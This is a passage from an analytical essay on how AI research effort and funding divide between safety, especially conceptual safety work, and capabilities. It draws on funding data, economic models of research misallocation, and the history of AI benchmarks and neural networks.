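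Low total spending does not show that good projects went without money. Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research, wrote that a shortage of staff able to assess proposals had limited Open Philanthropy's giving in that area. When he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. More money would not have immediately helped with either shortage. The shortage of ready projects might be a sign that too few people had entered the field earlier.

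### Independent research in China

Almost all of this philanthropic money is Western. ChinaTalk describes meeting talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full time, but says independent organisations there have "basically no money". China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. In ChinaTalk's view, the main obstacle is the law on charities and foreign organisations.

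China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law passed that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. In the years after it passed, many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad came to receive that share from within China. Chinese donors mostly favour established causes such as health and education.

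Safety research in China happens mainly in state-backed institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people already employed by universities and state bodies.

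This may matter more for conceptual research than for experiments. A ChinaTalk writer recalls that in 2019 many ideas about AI safety still sounded like science fiction, and that Western researchers could pursue strange or unpopular questions because politicians weren't interested. An independent nonprofit can still pay a young researcher to do that for years, while a state body is more likely to want credentials and an agreed agenda first. This is one observer's judgement, and it doesn't cover conceptual research in Chinese philosophy departments, which don't depend on charity.

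### Companies that put research first

Investors have recently backed "neolabs", companies that do research for years before they sell anything. Singh (2026), citing figures from *The Economist*, reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that founders set up 29 of them in two years and raised $23 billion, about 42 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code.

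Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told an interviewer that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. He promised no product or revenue. Investors had given his company, Safe Superintelligence, $3 billion by January 2026, and Singh gives a later total of $8 billion. At first, this looks like a large sum for long-run questions.

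Most of the neolabs, however, are looking for new ways to make AI more capable or cheaper. Flapping Airplanes is trying to train and run models with less data and computing power. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later that year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started, raised about $1 billion to build systems that understand the physical world, according to the same article. Discovery Loop, whose founders include Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion to have AI systems run and improve machine learning experiments, Inc. Russia reports.

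These projects are uncertain and may take years, but their results can eventually be tested, such as by checking whether a model learns from less data than its rivals. They are capability research by the definition used here, even when they begin with an unusual idea. Funding for the neolabs shows that some investors will wait for results, but it isn't evidence that investors fund questions that argument alone can settle.

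Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify because it says its single goal is a safe superintelligence and that it will advance both safety and capabilities while keeping safety ahead. If the $23 billion includes all of its $8 billion, about a third of the neolabs' money could count as either safety or capability research, depending on how the company is classified. The company is secretive, and how much of that money pays for conceptual work is unknown. Mint reports that the neolabs are also drawing promising students out of universities. This could leave fewer people free to choose other questions.

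### The breadth of the field

The division of research effort can also be measured by how widely researchers spread across topics. Klinger and colleagues (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used several measures of the variety of subjects in a large collection of AI preprints. Variety increased at first, as deep learning arrived and researchers tried it in many settings. It then stopped growing and may have begun to fall in the most recent years studied.

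A field can become less varied while every topic in it grows. Suppose 1,000 papers are spread evenly over ten topics. Some years later there are 10,000 papers, with 5,500 on one topic and 500 on each of the other nine. Every topic has at least five times as many papers as before. One common measure of variety, the "effective number" of topics, is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the topics' shares. In this example, it falls from 10 to about 3.

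Klinger and colleagues also found that companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities and public bodies did, mainly those useful in the digital economy, such as language processing, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also worked on a fairly narrow range. Smaller universities may therefore have helped keep the field varied.

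These results are now out of date, since large language models have changed what most of the field works on. No later measurement of the same kind seems to exist. Hao and colleagues studied scientists in many disciplines who use AI tools, so their results can't serve as a substitute. Variety of topic also doesn't imply variety of method, since papers on a hundred topics could all be experiments.

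According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. The rest came from collaborations or other bodies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42.

The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or drawing many citations, so the list is incomplete. It also excludes work that isn't a model, such as a philosophical argument or an interpretability method, so it can't show that universities have stopped mattering to AI research. The figures do show that anyone who needs a leading model to experiment on now depends on companies. Conceptual researchers depend on companies less, though they may still need to know how the models work.

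### Computing power

No company seems to publish a current breakdown of its computing power between capabilities and safety, and there is no good outside estimate. Such a breakdown would be especially useful because experimental research increasingly depends on computing power. OpenAI made the best-known commitment in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to safety research and set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Mint reports that within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

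Even an exact breakdown would reveal little about conceptual research by people, because they mostly need time and colleagues. That could change if AI systems start doing the work. At the hourly costs Chen and colleagues gave, $1 million would buy about 6,700 human hours or 250,000 automated ones. The number of automated hours a company spent on a question would then measure its effort far better than a head count does, though it would not measure the quality of the work.

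| What people counted | Result | Conceptual part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,794 conference papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | 2,328 on safety (4.2%); 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 so far | 37 papers in three topics (0.07% of all papers) | Classification published in 2026 |
| More than 11,000 employees of four companies, 2026 | 373 on safety (about 3.4%) | Unknown | Mint |
| 378 publications by three companies, up to 2025 | Safety share rising at two, falling at Anthropic | Unknown | Finke |
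| Grants by 11 safety funders | About $550 million in 2025; $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Unknown | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Unknown | Stanford HAI |
| Money raised by 29 neolabs in two years | $23 billion | Unknown; most known projects aim at capabilities | Singh |
| 95 notable models, 2025 | 87 from companies, 1 from a university | Not applicable | Stanford HAI |
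| Computing power for safety | OpenAI promised 20% in 2023; no current figure | Unknown | Mint |

### From a small share to a neglected field

The counts all show that safety is a small minority of AI research and that far more money goes into AI as a business. They also show that machine learning researchers have not been giving safety less and less attention. They support adamShimi's 2021 complaint that applied work had dwarfed conceptual work, but only for the main conferences, because nobody has counted the essays and books.

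Errors in the counts strongly affect whether conceptual research looks neglected. This calculation uses papers as a stand-in for researchers and again assumes that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its size. With 37 papers in the three conceptual topics and 2,291 in the rest of safety, the next conceptual researcher would add more than the next experimental one if conceptual problems were worth more than about 1/62 as much as experimental ones, given both their importance and how soluble they are. If the conceptual count were instead 740, as in the invented example, the threshold would be about 1/3.

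Many people who doubt the value of argument without tests could still accept the first threshold but easily reject the second. The data can't show which threshold is nearer the truth or how solvable the problems are.

Shares of money are even harder to interpret, because conceptual research costs less than experimental research. If a conceptual researcher costs $150,000 a year and an experimental one costs $500,000 including computing power (both figures are invented), a field with equal numbers of each would spend only 23% of its money on conceptual research. The same difficulty affects proposals to reserve a minimum share of AI budgets for safety, since a company could meet such a target with jailbreak tests alone.

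A survey of how researchers spend their time would show more about the division of effort than another count of papers. Researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits could report how many hours they spent in the past month on questions that no available experiment or proof could answer. Their answers would depend on memory and on how they understood the question. But they would include conceptual work that every count so far has classified as something else, such as the week an experimenter spends working out what her benchmark should measure.

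## Why researchers may crowd into near-term work

A small field may be the right size, but that is harder to believe if researchers choose topics for rewards that don't match the value of the work. Economists have described two ways research effort can be misallocated. Funders often can't keep most of the benefit of research, so they pay for too little of it. Researchers competing for the same reward can also crowd onto one problem, even if whoever solves it receives the solution's full value.

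### Who keeps the benefits

The economist Richard Nelson made the first argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research, as the US National Science Foundation defines it, seeks fuller knowledge of a subject without specific applications in mind. Applied research aims to meet a specific, recognised need. According to *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019), Nelson observed that successful basic projects "very often have practical value in many fields". The company that pays for such a project usually does business in only a few of those fields.

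Suppose a project costs 10 units and is worth 6 units to each of five industries (these figures are invented). The world would gain a net 20 units. A company in only one of the industries would lose 4, so it won't pay for the project, but a company in three of them would gain 8. Nelson therefore thought that a broad technological base gave a company more reason to do basic research. Du Pont, for example, believed that any breakthrough in a new area of chemistry would probably be useful to it, so it let the chemist Carothers study very large molecules with no practical aim, and his work led to nylon.

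Kenneth Arrow generalised the argument in 1962. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he expects private enterprise to invest too little in research because research is risky, because inventors can keep only part of its value, and because of "increasing returns in use", which means roughly that more people can use an existing result at little extra cost. He expects the shortfall to be greater for more basic research. Letting companies keep more of the value could reduce the shortfall, but it would also prevent other people from making full use of what those companies know.

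Akcigit and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of the problem using 13,708 annual observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006, including survey answers on how much each firm spent on basic and applied research. As Nelson would have expected, firms active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work. They combined this pattern with patent citations and data on firms' growth to fit a model of the whole economy. In the fitted model, firms took no account of 68% of the benefits that basic research brought to other industries, and the resulting misallocation reduced welfare by the equivalent of 4.6 percentage points of consumption.

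The total amount of research in the model was nearly right, but firms did too little basic research and too much applied research. An equal subsidy for both therefore made the excess of applied research worse. The best policy subsidised basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. This would give firms a reason to relabel applied projects as basic, but the policy still helped as long as they mislabelled fewer than about half of them. These figures depend on the model's structure as well as the data, because nobody can directly observe how much one industry benefits from another's research.

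### Too many people on a good problem

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) deliberately assume that the reward for solving a problem equals the solution's value to society. In their model, the number of researchers is fixed, everyone knows in advance what each problem is worth, and anyone may work on any problem. Each additional researcher on a problem raises the chance of solving it by less than the one before. Everyone working on a problem is equally likely to solve it first and take the whole reward, so their expected reward is the same as if they shared it equally.

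Suppose ten researchers can each choose between a popular problem and a quiet field. If n people work on the popular problem, they produce a total of 100(1 − 0.5<sup>n</sup>) units and share them equally. This would be their average output if a solution were worth 100 units and each person had an independent, even chance of finding it. Each person in the quiet field produces and keeps 12 units.

| People on the popular problem | Their total output | Each person's share | Added by the last to join | Output of all ten researchers |
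|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 158.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 171.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 165.8 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 123.6 |
| 9 | 99.8 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 111.8 |

People join the popular problem as long as a share of it is worth more than 12 units, so eight of the ten researchers end up working on it. None of the eight wants to leave, and neither of the two in the quiet field wants to switch, since a ninth person would get only 11.1 units. Together the ten produce 123.6 units, while the best division, with three people on the popular problem and seven in the quiet field, would produce 171.5. The eighth person receives about 12.5 units but adds only 0.4 to the popular problem's output, and the rest comes out of the other seven people's shares.

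Hopenhayn and Squintani's main result extends this to a range of problems. Under competition, problems with returns above a certain level get more researchers than they should, those below it get fewer, and some problems worth working on get none. By returns they mean the expected reward for a given amount of effort, so a "hot" problem can be a minor one that is quick to solve. An important but difficult problem can get too few researchers, as Lee (2020) found in a related model that they cite.

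They also find that competition makes people solve good problems too soon. In their example, two researchers have two rounds to work on a problem worth 3 and another worth 1. One person solves a problem with probability 3/8 in a round, and two people working together solve it with probability 1/2. If there were only one round, working together on the larger problem and taking one each would both be worth 1.5 on average. Over two rounds, splitting up first is slightly better, at about 2.55 against 2.50, because it more often leaves the larger problem for the second round. But a researcher choosing for herself expects 1.25 if she joins her rival on the larger problem and only 0.90 if she takes the smaller one. She gets only part of the benefit of leaving good problems for later.

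Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough estimates of the loss vary widely. In the simplest version, with no second round, the best division of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the one competition produces. When they let new problems keep arriving and use published estimates of what patents are worth, competition delivers only 17% to 28% of the attainable value, depending on the cost of switching problems. The larger estimate relies on the assumption, among others, that finishing one problem has no effect on which new ones appear. They acknowledge that the loss would be smaller if solving good problems tended to lead to more good ones.

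### When the crowd does little harm

The loss in the worked example arises because everyone on a problem gets an average share even though their contributions differ. If everyone received only what they added, the third person would get 12.5 units on the popular problem and stay, and the fourth would get 6.3 and leave. An owner of the popular problem would also stop at three, since she could hire researchers for 12 units each and the fourth wouldn't be worth the wage. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the failure occurs because nobody owns an unsolved problem. A laboratory director is in much the same position as an owner, so this waste is likely to be greater between competing companies than within one.

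Sharing rewards doesn't distort the choice between fields if people get in each other's way to the same degree in each. For example, if output in both fields grew with the square root of the number of people, a newcomer to either would add half of what she received and take the other half from her colleagues. Competition also does no harm if extra researchers never duplicate each other's work and people can move freely to the next problem. In that case, it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem first and then go on to the others.

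Moving researchers to the quiet field also helps much only if that field is productive. If each person there produced 0.3 units instead of 12, all ten researchers would choose the popular problem and produce 99.9 units. The best division, with eight on the popular problem and two in the quiet field, would produce only 100.2. Someone who doubts that conceptual research gets anywhere can therefore accept Hopenhayn and Squintani's analysis and still see no reason to move researchers into conceptual work.

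Researchers may also care about more than the reward. If four of the ten prefer the quiet field whatever the reward, at most six will work on the popular problem, and total output rises to 146.4 units. Such preferences probably matter in conceptual research on AI, since people such as the founders of MIRI's agent foundations team entered the field because they thought its questions were important.

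Crowding gets worse when people in the quiet field can keep only part of the value they produce. If each could keep only half of the 12 units they produce, all ten people would choose the popular problem, and total output would drop from 123.6 units to 99.9.

Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants or subsidies that favour the less rewarding problems, as governments already do with drugs for rare diseases. In the example, charging each person on the popular problem 15 units would leave exactly three people working on it. A general tax break for research wouldn't help, because it leaves the choice of problem to the competing researchers. Stronger patents wouldn't help either, since in this model whoever solves a problem already receives its full value.

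### Long grants and races to be first

Evidence that funding rules change what scientists do comes mainly from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appoints people for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH at the time had shorter review cycles, set out the expected results in advance and was less forgiving at renewal.

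After being appointed, the institute's scientists produced about 39% more papers than the comparison group, and about 96% more papers that ranked in the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often.

The institute chooses scientists it expects to do well, so they might have improved more than others even without the appointment. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists with similar careers and measured changes before and after appointment. These methods can't remove an advantage that the selection committee noticed but the data don't record. However, the institute's scientists also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which we would expect if they were taking more risks, but not if the committee were simply good at choosing successful scientists. The appointments also brought money and prestige,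 so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the longer horizon alone.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined what happens when scientists race to publish first. They studied 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had worked out for the first time and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite the result, based on what scientists knew about the protein beforehand.

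In the same study, projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely than those at the 10th to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. So the structures that mattered most to other scientists tended to be the least carefully done.

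Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why quality is lower for important proteins. Adjusting for the size of the molecule hardly changed Hill and Stein's result. They also looked at government-funded groups that were assigned to cover many kinds of protein and published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups, although the proteins should have been just as hard for them. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

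Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of cost assumptions.

Using the same data, Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. If losers receive credit that doesn't come out of the winner's share, a popular problem will attract even more people than it does in the worked example.

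### How far this applies to AI

These studies cover French firms, protein structures and biomedical grants, and Hopenhayn and Squintani calibrated their model with patent data. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) comes closer because it concerns government support for computing research, though that is still very different from funding work on the moral status of machines. The report defends public funding of exploratory research mainly because such research guides and complements companies' applied work, and less because of the new products it might produce.

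Basic research isn't the same as conceptual research. Under the National Science Foundation's definition, work on the shutdown problem is probably applied research, since Soares and colleagues wanted to meet a specific need, but it is largely conceptual. Recht's proposed experiments on why gradient descent works so well are basic research that anyone with a computer can check. Some capability research is basic too, such as looking for a new way for models to learn from less data. A government that followed Akcigit and colleagues' advice in AI might therefore pay mostly for capability research.

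A company may gain little from answering a conceptual question. If it worked out which AI systems have moral status, it would not have a product to sell, and it might no longer be able to delete or retrain its models as it liked. If it found a reliable way to make AI systems accept correction, it would gain some customers and avoid some accidents, but most of the benefit would go to the public and to later generations, and some to its competitors. Nelson and Arrow's reasoning applies to these cases, although Akcigit and colleagues' numbers do not apply to them.

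The same reasoning suggests that capability research is underpaid as well. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations are worth about twice as much to society as to the companies that make them. AI companies may keep a larger share of the value than average because they keep many details of their leading models secret, but users and imitators still get part of it. Capability research is overpaid compared with conceptual research only if its benefits are easier to keep or it does harm that the companies don't pay for. Soares would say it does such harm, because he thinks faster progress in capabilities leaves too little time to solve alignment.

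The argument about capture explains why companies left to themselves would do too little conceptual research. But universities and philanthropists also fund some, and without a count of that money nobody can say how much research is missing today, if any.

Crowding looks plausible in capability research. Improving a coding benchmark score is quick and the result is easy to show to investors, which makes it a hot problem in Hopenhayn and Squintani's sense even if each improvement is small. They point out that rivals who keep their progress secret repeat each other's intermediate steps, so doubling the number of competitors usually doesn't double the speed of progress. AI companies that withhold their training methods probably duplicate work in this way.

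The assumption that the number of researchers is fixed fits AI less well, because the field draws people in from elsewhere. The eighth person on a popular AI problem might otherwise have worked on medical imaging or in finance, not on conceptual research. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect their result to hold even if the number of researchers can grow somewhat. Researchers also differ in their skills. An engineer who trains models may have little to contribute to moral philosophy, and switching fields takes time and effort. The crowding argument applies best to people who could do either kind of work, such as a mathematics student choosing between a neolab and agent foundations.

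Deadlines strengthen the case for moving some of these people. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a problem keeps its value until somebody solves it, so solving the good ones is less urgent than competitors suppose. This seems true of many capability problems, since a method for training cheaper models would still be useful two years later. Time-sensitive questions lose value if they are answered late, so competition gives people who could work on either kind another reason to follow Bostrom and choose the question with the deadline.

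### Crowding into theory

The popular problem in the worked example could be a famous conjecture rather than a practical problem, and the less popular field could be careful measurement. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that prizes and academic careers may draw researchers towards a few high-profile breakthroughs when they should be spreading out. They call this plausible but offer no data. The simultaneous proofs of Parisi's conjecture may be an example.

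If LeCun is right about why researchers abandoned neural networks, the demand for proofs caused similar crowding within AI. Commercial incentives can also favour difficult projects. In Lemus and Bryan's (2017) model, companies race for easy discoveries of lower value, but they also work on hard inventions when they can keep a larger share of their value to society, so they can take on too many radical projects as well as too few.

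Theory is very unlikely to be drawing too many people away from experiments in machine learning today, since the field's main conferences publish so few conceptual papers. Crowding within conceptual research is more likely. Few people work in it, and a newcomer can win attention by responding to a problem that well-known people have already discussed, even if another is more urgent. A race would probably do more damage there than in structural biology, where quality measures reveal poor results and another team can usually repeat the experiment. Conceptual research has no such measures, and there may be no time for a second attempt at a time-sensitive question.

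Funders who want more conceptual work could make things worse if their rewards draw too many researchers to one question. A large prize for solving the shutdown problem, for example, might lead eight out of ten researchers to work on it, leaving two to study which AI systems have moral status. Longer appointments that let researchers choose their own questions seem less likely to do this, but Azoulay and colleagues' evidence for them comes from laboratories, where funders can more easily judge afterwards whether researchers used their freedom well.

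## What the history of AI shows

The history of AI offers a rough test of these arguments about incentives, because the field began to judge and reward work in a new way in the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) divides AI research from 1956 to 2021 into three periods. For about thirty years, researchers chose their own questions and had no agreed way to tell who was making progress. Then American defence funders got them to compete on shared tests. After 2012, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) crowded out most other techniques.

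Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who introduced the tests, and read archives and old magazine editorials. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five techniques. For the early decades, which this search doesn't cover, they relied on documents and on people who had studied in the founders' groups, since many of the founders had died.

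### Thirty years of rival schools

The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 never agreed on what intelligence was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems with rules of thumb, as people do. John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Marvin Minsky favoured many small modules working together. At Cornell, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt modelled his machines on brain cells. They couldn't settle the disagreement by comparing their systems with a mind or a brain, because nobody understood either well enough.

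Researchers couldn't settle the question by building things either. Computers were so weak that researchers worked on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and hoped their methods would carry over to harder ones. The methods rarely did. A program that must consider 30 options at each step faces 900 possibilities after two steps and 729 million after six.

Funding for AI research continued for a long time. Most federal support came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other parts of the Department of Defense, according to the National Academies. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects. Leading groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT received two or three million dollars a year with few conditions, and their researchers helped the agency plan what to fund next. In the 1980s, some DARPA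 managers lacked the expertise to evaluate the results, so they judged them by how nervous the speakers looked.

These grants resemble the long, flexible appointments that seemed to help the biologists in Azoulay and colleagues' study. But biologists could usually find out eventually whose experiments had worked, whereas AI researchers had no such check. Koch and Peterson think the AI researchers made up for it with hype. By the early 1980s companies were rushing to sell expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule that men can't have one. When such products disappointed buyers, funding collapsed. *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (Cohen and Howe, 1988) proposed ways to evaluate each stage of an AI project, but by then the collapse had begun.

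Early AI is a discouraging precedent for conceptual research. Koch and Peterson compare it to philosophy, where rival schools grow up around strong personalities and nobody can decide between them. The comparison isn't exact, because AI's founders did write programs. They might have settled more of their disputes if they'd had computers fast enough to try their ideas on real problems.

### Keeping score in speech recognition

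In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea". He accused speech recognition's promoters of deceit. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

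Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in 1985 for programs that transcribe speech. The organisers would test the programs on recordings that no team had heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's program followed hand-written rules about language. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities learned from recordings to find the words most likely to have produced a series of sounds. BBN's model won narrowly. A year later five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won easily.

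Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, but theoretically minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contests settled a dispute that years of argument had left open, although they scored programs crudely, by counting the words they got right. A program that turns "do not enter" into "do enter" gets two of the three words right but reverses the meaning.

The episode is good evidence for building and measuring first, but it has limits. People can agree on what a speaker said, so they can agree on the score. Computers and digital recordings had also improved a great deal by 1987, and hand-written rules might have won the same contest in 1970. Pierce's attack also did not lead straight to progress, since Sears made his proposal sixteen years later and the field was short of money for most of that time.

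Researchers disliked the contests at first. The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared the contests to "being in first grade again". Campolo (2025) recounts in *State-of-the-Art*, drawing on Liberman's talks, that the same researchers were soon scoring their programs after every change and found it addictive. Campolo thinks benchmarks caught on in machine learning partly because the field had always been quarrelsome, and rankings ended arguments without either side having to persuade the other.

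### Funding and publishing by score

Benchmarks let funders see what their money had bought without understanding the methods, and also let them decide what researchers worked on. DARPA picked the problems, divided them into measurable tasks, and invited company laboratories to compete with universities. Companies later sponsored their own contests. Researchers who had studied about 400 institutions told AIhub that about 12 of those institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. People now use many of those datasets for tasks other than the ones they were made for.

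Benchmarks gradually changed what researchers could publish. A record score became almost a requirement for acceptance at the main machine learning venues, though it wasn't always enough. Early papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. If one method reaches 90% accuracy with a thousand examples and 91% with a million, while another reaches 60% and then 93%, a learning curve shows that the first is much better when data are scarce. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves, and they make the second method look better.

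AI research stayed quite varied through about 25 years of benchmarking. Several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, were popular at different times in the 1990s and 2000s. Koch and Peterson explain that small datasets and slow computers kept the methods' scores close together. Reviewers also still cared about simplicity, efficiency and mathematical guarantees. Benchmarks therefore can't have ended this variety alone.

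### The fall and return of neural networks

Neural networks lost favour twice. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that Rosenblatt's simple networks couldn't solve certain easy problems, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with extra "hidden" layers can solve them, and in 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train these networks. But training was slow, needed a lot of manual adjustment and might not find the best solution. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods.

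In the alchemy exchange, LeCun blames the demand for mathematical guarantees. In *Position*, a paper on the drawbacks of relying on benchmarks, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) put more weight on test scores, because support vector machines appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Both explanations could be right, since a reviewer in 2000 could have rejected a paper on neural networks for its weak theory, its poor scores or the difficulty of getting the network to work.

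In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a modest long-term programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton, which brought together a small group of researchers who still believed in the approach, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme is a good example of patient funding for an unfashionable idea, but nobody can say how much later success depended on it. Other people made two essential contributions. Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors made for video games could greatly speed up training, and a separate team assembled ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures.

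At the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet beat its closest rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the earlier network had about 10,000. The processors and pictures AlexNet needed became available only in the late 2000s, so the years when neural networks were neglected may have delayed the field by less than the decade that LeCun's account suggests. Supporters had argued for neural networks for years, but the neglect ended when this one benchmark contest persuaded almost everybody.

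In Koch and Peterson's counts, papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013 while papers on other techniques stayed about level, so their share of the field shrank. Larger networks with more data kept raising benchmark scores, and a few companies had the computers and data to build them. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes deep learning and benchmarks as reinforcing each other. Large networks excel at accuracy, which benchmarks measure, and they are so hard to understand that reviewers have little besides the score to judge them by.

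This is plausible, but the counts would look much the same if researchers had switched simply because deep learning worked better. The counts also stop in 2018. The interviews support the idea that incentives mattered, though some interviewees were well-known critics of the field.

The history of neural networks can also make neglected ideas look like better bets than they are, because people rarely tell the stories of those that failed. A funder in 2004 might have had 20 unfashionable techniques to choose from, one of which would eventually transform the field. Supporting all 20 for ten years at $1 million a year each would have cost $200 million. If the money brought the successful technique forward by a year, that year would have to be worth more than $200 million for the programme to pay for itself. Deep learning would easily have been worth that much, but few techniques turn out to be.

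### Nilsson's forecast

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that AI began with the aim of writing programs that could solve problems as generally as people do, then turned to programs that performed well in narrow specialities. He thought the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

He was a couple of decades early. For most of that time researchers competed on particular tasks, such as labelling pictures, translating sentences or, in DARPA's contests, building driverless cars. His description of the eventual programs has held up much better than his timing. The coding agents of 2026 are general language models that call on narrow programs to search files and run tests, and OpenAI's mathematical model used a specialised program to check many of its proofs.

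The field got there because companies trained ever larger networks to predict the next word in a text, a narrow task with a numerical score, and not because it went back to its founding questions. Koch and Peterson consider this perhaps the greatest argument in favour of the benchmark era, since AI came closer to its original aim by concentrating on commercial tasks, without a theory of how the mind works. Nilsson might have answered that somebody still had to keep that aim in view. OpenAI, which built the best-known of these models, had declared general intelligence its goal by 2018, and that may have influenced what it chose to scale up.

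A field can neglect a long-run aim for decades and still move towards it by accident. That happened with general capability, where every step has obvious commercial value, but it may not happen with questions that nobody earns money by answering.

### Ideas whose value appears late

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one use and later proves decisive for another. Bones that once worked the jaw, for example, became part of the mammalian ear. Similarly, in 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the mathematics behind backpropagation in a thesis on rounding errors that never mentioned neural networks. Sequence models developed for translation later helped researchers predict the shapes of proteins. Neither Linnainmaa nor the translation researchers could have aimed at these later uses.

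Such ideas have to survive until somebody needs them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fewer survive when one way of scoring dominates, and they call the loss an "exaptation tax". An established technique has years of accumulated software and carefully tuned settings, so a newcomer needs both a new idea and a competitive score. For example, researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until the mid-2010s. High computing costs also keep some people out of the field. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents in which small teams more often broke with existing lines of work, while large teams developed them.

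Another argument is that researchers once asked whether machines could behave intelligently, and now want them to do so while being aligned, interpretable and safe. Whether a system is aligned depends on standards that people have to work out among themselves, while whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who checks.

Fairness, which researchers have studied for longer than alignment, shows how difficult it is to choose what to measure. Lotfi and colleagues cite a proof that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose two groups of 100 prisoners are due for release, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will commit another crime. A program identifies 80% of the future offenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are future offenders. By both measures, it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in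 the first group who won't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Researchers can't determine which measure a fairness benchmark ought to use by collecting more data.

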